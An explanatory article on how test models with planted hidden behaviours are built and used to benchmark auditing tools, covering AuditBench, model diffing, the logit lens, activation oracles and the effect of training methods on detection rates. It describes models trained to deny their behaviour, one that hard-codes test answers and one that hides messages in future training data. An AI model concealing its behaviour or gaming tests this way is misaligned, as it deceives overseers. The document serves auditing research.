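Researchers can calculate a detection rate only for models whose planted behaviour they already know. Nobody knows this for all the models in a public repository, so researchers make test models, often called model organisms, by training a chosen behaviour into an ordinary model. The training method can affect the detection rate as much as the choice of detector. For example, two models trained to mention whales may do so equally often, yet a detector that reads activations may find the behaviour easily in one and miss it in the other.

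### Worst-case, natural and constructed test models

*Three types of model organism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts test models by purpose. Researchers make worst-case models, such as the Sleeper Agents models, as hard as possible for a safety method, on the theory that a method that works on them will also work on real models. Natural models come from a realistic training process with some plausible change, and show how a fault could arise in practice. Examples are the models that became broadly misaligned after training on narrow bad advice. Constructed models have a property that researchers trained in directly, by whatever means worked, to study it. Models trained on false facts are a typical example.

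Readers of the post asked how worst-case models differ from constructed ones, since researchers train the property directly into both. One answer was that worst-case models are for testing safety methods, while constructed ones are for learning how real models might behave. Another reader objected to relying on the hope that a test model is harder than reality, arguing that a test model can show that a failure is possible but never that it is absent.

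The post counts the models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) as worst-case. Their makers trained them not to admit what they do, which makes them difficult in one respect. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may make them easier to audit than a model whose fault emerged more diffusely. A method that scores well on these models therefore may not work on real ones.

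### AuditBench

AuditBench, released in February 2026, contains 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many answers. Others, such as scepticism about AI regulation, appear only when the conversation turns to a particular subject, in this case a specific law.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests that had revealed the behaviour. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again to stop this. They used either supervised fine-tuning on answers without the admissions, or Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also trains the model away from answers that contain them. Combining fourteen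 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing admissions gave 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. In all 13 configurations it could talk to the model and add to its system prompt, and in 12 it also had an extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another model judged that any of them described the behaviour. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each model.

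With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It has a second model write the openings of up to 100 texts, which the suspect model then continues without the markers that normally set out a conversation. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, and in two-thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

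The overall figure hides a large difference between the models. On document-trained models, the best tool's success rate was 86.6 per cent after supervised training against admissions and 82.6 per cent after KTO. Since all four groups are the same size, its average on the demonstration-trained models must have been about

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 ≈ 31 per cent

The tool has the suspect model continue documents, so it suits models that learned their behaviour from documents.

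Five of the tools used activations: the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering vector. The table gives their average gain over conversation alone.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against admissions | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | supervised | +6.7 |
| Demonstrations | supervised | +0.9 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 |

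These tools helped on one group and did harm on two, but the four figures average about 0.1, so a single overall score would make the tools seem to make no difference.

The mixture of test models can also reverse a ranking. Suppose detector A finds 80 per cent of behaviours planted with documents and 20 per cent of those planted with demonstrations, while detector B finds 45 per cent of both. If *w* is the share of document-trained models in the test, A's overall score is

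80w + 20(1 − w)

If half the test models learned from documents, detector A beats detector B by 50 to 45. If only a quarter did, A scores 35 and B wins, although neither detector has changed.

Methods that compare a model with its original show the same divide. *AuditBench* was also the testing ground for *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 study of two such methods. One of them keeps only the largest part of the change to each weight matrix, which in the earlier notation amounts to

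W′ = W_reference + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

This method did much better than previous ones on models trained on documents, but hardly better than the baseline on models trained on demonstrations. The other method exaggerates differences in logits, as Goodfire's does, and performed about as well. It also worked when a reference with a safety prompt replaced the original model.

The comparison cannot show whether documents left a stronger trace than demonstrations because of their format or because the demonstration data was diluted. Half of the demonstration data consisted of ordinary conversations, and Sheshadri and colleagues describe no such mixing for the documents.

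Demonstration-trained models are not the harder case for every method. *WaXup* (2026) trains models to describe their own planted behaviour, and used the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen 3 14B. Its improvements were largest on the two demonstration-trained groups, at 5.1 and 7.3 percentage points, compared with 3.7 on the document-trained models that had supervised training against admitting their behaviour.

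Scores also depend on how well a tool is built. With one of AuditBench's steering vectors, meant to make models more honest, the agent succeeded in only 22.3 per cent of runs, well below its rate with conversation alone. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a rebuilt version that uses different example answers and applies the vector differently. On the document-trained models, it found about 83 to 91 per cent of the behaviours, against 35 to 39 per cent for the original tool. The low score was due to that version of the tool, not to a limit of honesty steering in general.

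The ranking of tools also depends on the agent using them, and a better agent might have produced a different ranking. For one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

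### One behaviour, seven training methods

AuditBench's models were not matched for how often they show their behaviour, so some may be easier to audit because the behaviour is stronger. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tried to remove this difference. They studied 61 test models built on the small models OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each test model has one of three harmless habits: it gives false facts about baking cakes, favours Italian food, or brings up submarines when the subject is military.

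The researchers planted the habits in seven ways. In the most realistic, they altered or added less than 2.5 per cent of the examples in OLMo's own preference data and repeated the preference training, which is close to what a data poisoner might do. The other six methods fine-tuned a finished model on preference pairs, demonstrations or documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

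The researchers then adjusted the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of examples until the models with a given habit showed it about equally often. On a final test of 435 prompts, nearly all were within six percentage points of the model with the habit built into its normal training. For OLMo, that model's rate was 30.6 per cent for cakes, 11.5 per cent for Italian food and 80.5 per cent for submarines. An unmodified OLMo mentioned submarines in 20.7 per cent of its answers to the military prompts, so the planted habit did not account for all the mentions.

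Some of the remaining differences could be due to chance. If the true rate is 30 per cent, the standard error with 435 prompts is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 435) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. For the difference between two such models it is about 3.1 points, so a gap of six is on the edge of what chance could explain.

Matching the expression rate did not make the habits equally easy to find. Activation oracles produced descriptions from prompts unrelated to the habits, and a language model guessed each habit from those descriptions. On average, 41.1 per cent of the judgments were correct for the trained models, but only 10.8 per cent for the models with the habit built into normal preference training. Steering with activation differences also did poorly on this second group. The logit lens was an exception on the Italian food models.

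Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 students, which are models trained on the answers of a test model or a prompted one. Each student came from the other model family, because Cloud, Le and colleagues had found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that traits can pass between models with the same starting weights through unrelated text. The researchers again matched the expression rates. The table shows how often guesses based on activation oracles were right.

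| Model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained test models, all methods | 41.1 |
| Students of trained test models | 16.3 |
| Students of demonstration-trained models | 28.9 |
| Students of document-trained models | 21.7 |
| Students of preference-trained models | 5.6 |

The researchers suggest that the original training data have an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace in models trained on them. A student model learns the habit from answers in its teacher's ordinary style, so it doesn't acquire that trace. If the researchers are right, detectors that do well on typical test models may partly be detecting the style of the training data.

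### Why the rankings are unstable

No training method was consistently the easiest to read. The order of the training methods changed between habits, between detection methods, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma or between neighbouring layers. The next table shows this for the logit lens on the OLMo submarine models. The score is the total probability of submarine-related words among the lens's top 100, averaged over positions in the text.

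| Training method | Second-last layer (%) | Last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Built into normal preference training | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Later preference training, mixed data | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| Later preference training, unmixed data | 10.1 | 20.8 |
| Demonstrations, mixed data | 0.8 | 16.2 |
| Demonstrations, unmixed data | 0.3 | 68.7 |

The model trained on unmixed demonstrations has the lowest score at one layer and by far the highest at the next. Scores as low as 0.3 per cent may be mostly noise, but the reversal is too large to be caused by noise.

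The wording of the training data also mattered. When Szablewski and colleagues planted the submarine habit again with newly generated examples, it was harder to find, although the models expressed it about as often. Logit lens results were also very different depending on whether the reference model was a version from before preference training or one that had gone through clean preference training.

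Random variation in training seems to have mattered less. Retraining the OLMo cake models with the data in two other orders changed the scores little, but this is only modest evidence, because the cake habit was generally hard to detect and so the scores had little room to vary.

Models with equal expression rates can also differ in how damaged they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the OLMo models and found that some had become worse at conversation. Of two cake models with the same expression rate, one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself. The logit lens tended to work better on models that had stayed closer to the original. Its score on a model had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the model's general knowledge and 0.61 with the quality of its conversation.

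Those correlations are uncertain because they come from only 19 models and three habits. They suggest that an unnatural trace in a test model makes a detector look better than it would on a real model, and that general damage to the test model may make the detector look worse.

To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues recommend blending the trained weights with the original ones:

W_blend = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

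The model keeps all of its added training at *q* = 1 and reverts to the original at *q* = 0. An intermediate value weakens the planted behaviour but preserves more of the model's other abilities. Researchers could also adjust *q* to match expression rates across models, instead of training each for a different length of time.

### The dispute over dilution

Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace in the activations. Szablewski and colleagues report that as few as one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones reliably had this effect. If so, researchers could make their test models more realistic by adding ordinary data.

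Szablewski and colleagues mixed in far more unrelated data, one example for every relevant one, and found no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing made the habit clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and little different in four. The logit lens results leaned moderately towards a weaker trace, but many were too close to noise to use. In the student models, mixing lowered the oracle-based score by an average of 17.4 percentage points when the teacher had learned from demonstrations, and raised it by an average of 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from documents.

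The two groups may have been measuring different things. Adding unrelated data to a fixed set of examples can weaken both the behaviour and its trace. Szablewski and colleagues compared models that showed the behaviour at similar rates, and to achieve this they sometimes gave the mixed model more of the relevant data. In preference training on cakes, the mixed OLMo model was trained on about 6,750 relevant pairs, compared with 2,688 for the unmixed one. The extra training could restore the trace along with the behaviour.

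This cannot be the whole explanation, because the adjustment went in the opposite direction for documents about cakes. There, the mixed model was trained on about 720 relevant examples and the unmixed one on 960. The adjustment varied from case to case, which may help explain why the effect of mixing varied too.

The type of training may also matter. If overfitting causes the trace, as Minder and colleagues suspect, fine-tuning on cakes adds a constant "cakes" signal to the activations. Suppose this signal doubles the probability of any answer about cakes. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss of each training answer falls by ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the signal. Preference training, with both halves of the formula given equal importance, depends on

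ln [ P_new(good) / P_old(good) ] − ln [ P_new(bad) / P_old(bad) ]

The good and bad answers in the cake pairs differed only in the fact at issue, so both would become twice as likely. The difference in log-probability gains would be ln 2 − ln 2 = 0, so training would gain nothing from the signal, and unrelated data would have little to remove. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it would not apply to the submarine pairs, where only the good answer mentioned submarines.

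The measurements also differed. Minder and colleagues averaged activation differences over the first five tokens of web text, at the middle layer. Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to conversations, including the first 32 tokens of the answers, and got their best results from late layers. Much of their unrelated data came from a dataset in which about 36 per cent of the entries were duplicates, so the data may have been less varied than its size suggests.

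Researchers could settle much of this by training models with several proportions of unrelated data, once with a fixed number of relevant examples and once with matched expression rates. Until then, we can't assume that a mixed model is a harder test than an unmixed one. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data arbitrarily, because it can damage the model in other ways.

### Test models made with a prompt

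A benchmark that included prompt steering would need models that show a behaviour because of an instruction. Szablewski and colleagues made six such models, one for each habit in each model family. They gave OLMo the instruction as a system prompt. Gemma has no separate place for a system prompt, so they put the instruction before the user's message.

It was hard to write instructions that worked at the right times. For OLMo, the submarine instruction was only a few sentences long, but the cake instruction had several hundred words and prohibited comparisons with baking, stories about baking and even remarks that baking was irrelevant. In five of the six cases, the expression rate was within 2.8 percentage points of the rate for the model with the habit built into normal training. In the sixth, it was 15 points too low.

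The habits also leaked into unrelated answers. On 1,000 general prompts, the six prompted models showed their habit between 1.5 and 12.5 per cent of the time. For the trained models in the main results, the average was 0.14 per cent and the maximum 1 per cent. If somebody read 120 answers to unrelated questions, the expected number with the habit would be

120 × 0.125 = 15

for the leakiest prompted model, and about 0.2 for an average trained one. A detector might therefore do better on the prompted model simply because the habit is in plain view.

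Activation oracles did very well on the prompted models. The leaks may explain this, but so may the way the instruction's effect was measured. Szablewski and colleagues subtracted a model's activations without the instruction from its activations with it. They excluded the instruction's own tokens, but attention still carries information from the instruction into the tokens that follow. An oracle that mentions submarines may therefore be detecting the instruction's topic rather than a general tendency to talk about submarines. The researchers kept these results out of their main comparison because of the leaks.

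Matching the leak rate as well as the expression rate would remove one problem but leave a more basic one. Prompting and training leave traces in different places, so some methods can detect only one of the two. A detector's average score over both kinds of model would mostly reflect how many of each the benchmark contained.

### What a fair comparison should report

Neither suite covers poisoning, prompt steering and corrective fine-tuning together. AuditBench uses "data poisoning" to name a behaviour in which the model hides messages in text that it treats as future training data. AuditBench also trains models not to admit their planted behaviour, which resembles a correction, but the agent's task was to find the behaviour and not the correction. Szablewski and colleagues come closer to covering all three because they use altered preference data and six prompted models, but they have no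 models whose developer removed a fault.

Some of the gaps would be easy to close if researchers reported more about their test models and settings:

- The expression rate with the hidden condition, without it and in the unmodified model, along with the number of prompts. Kane and colleagues checked how clearly AuditBench's Qwen models showed their behaviour before using them, and others could do the same.
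- Separate results for each kind of modification and each training method, including the worst. Students and models with the behaviour built into normal training should be among them, because they are often the hardest cases.
- The layer and other settings, chosen before the test. Szablewski and colleagues report the best of two or three layers, but an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour can't tell which layer is best.
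- False alarms on control models and on harmless fine-tunes. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour and the agent's instructions are to find it, so the success rates don't show what the agent would report about a clean model.
- The number of guesses. If a single guess had a 5 per cent chance of being right by luck, ten independent guesses would include a right one about 40 per cent of the time.
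- The access each method needs, including which reference model it uses. A method that works from ordinary answers may be more useful to a customer than one with a higher score that needs the original weights.
- The test model's general abilities compared with the original's, so that readers can see whether training damaged it.
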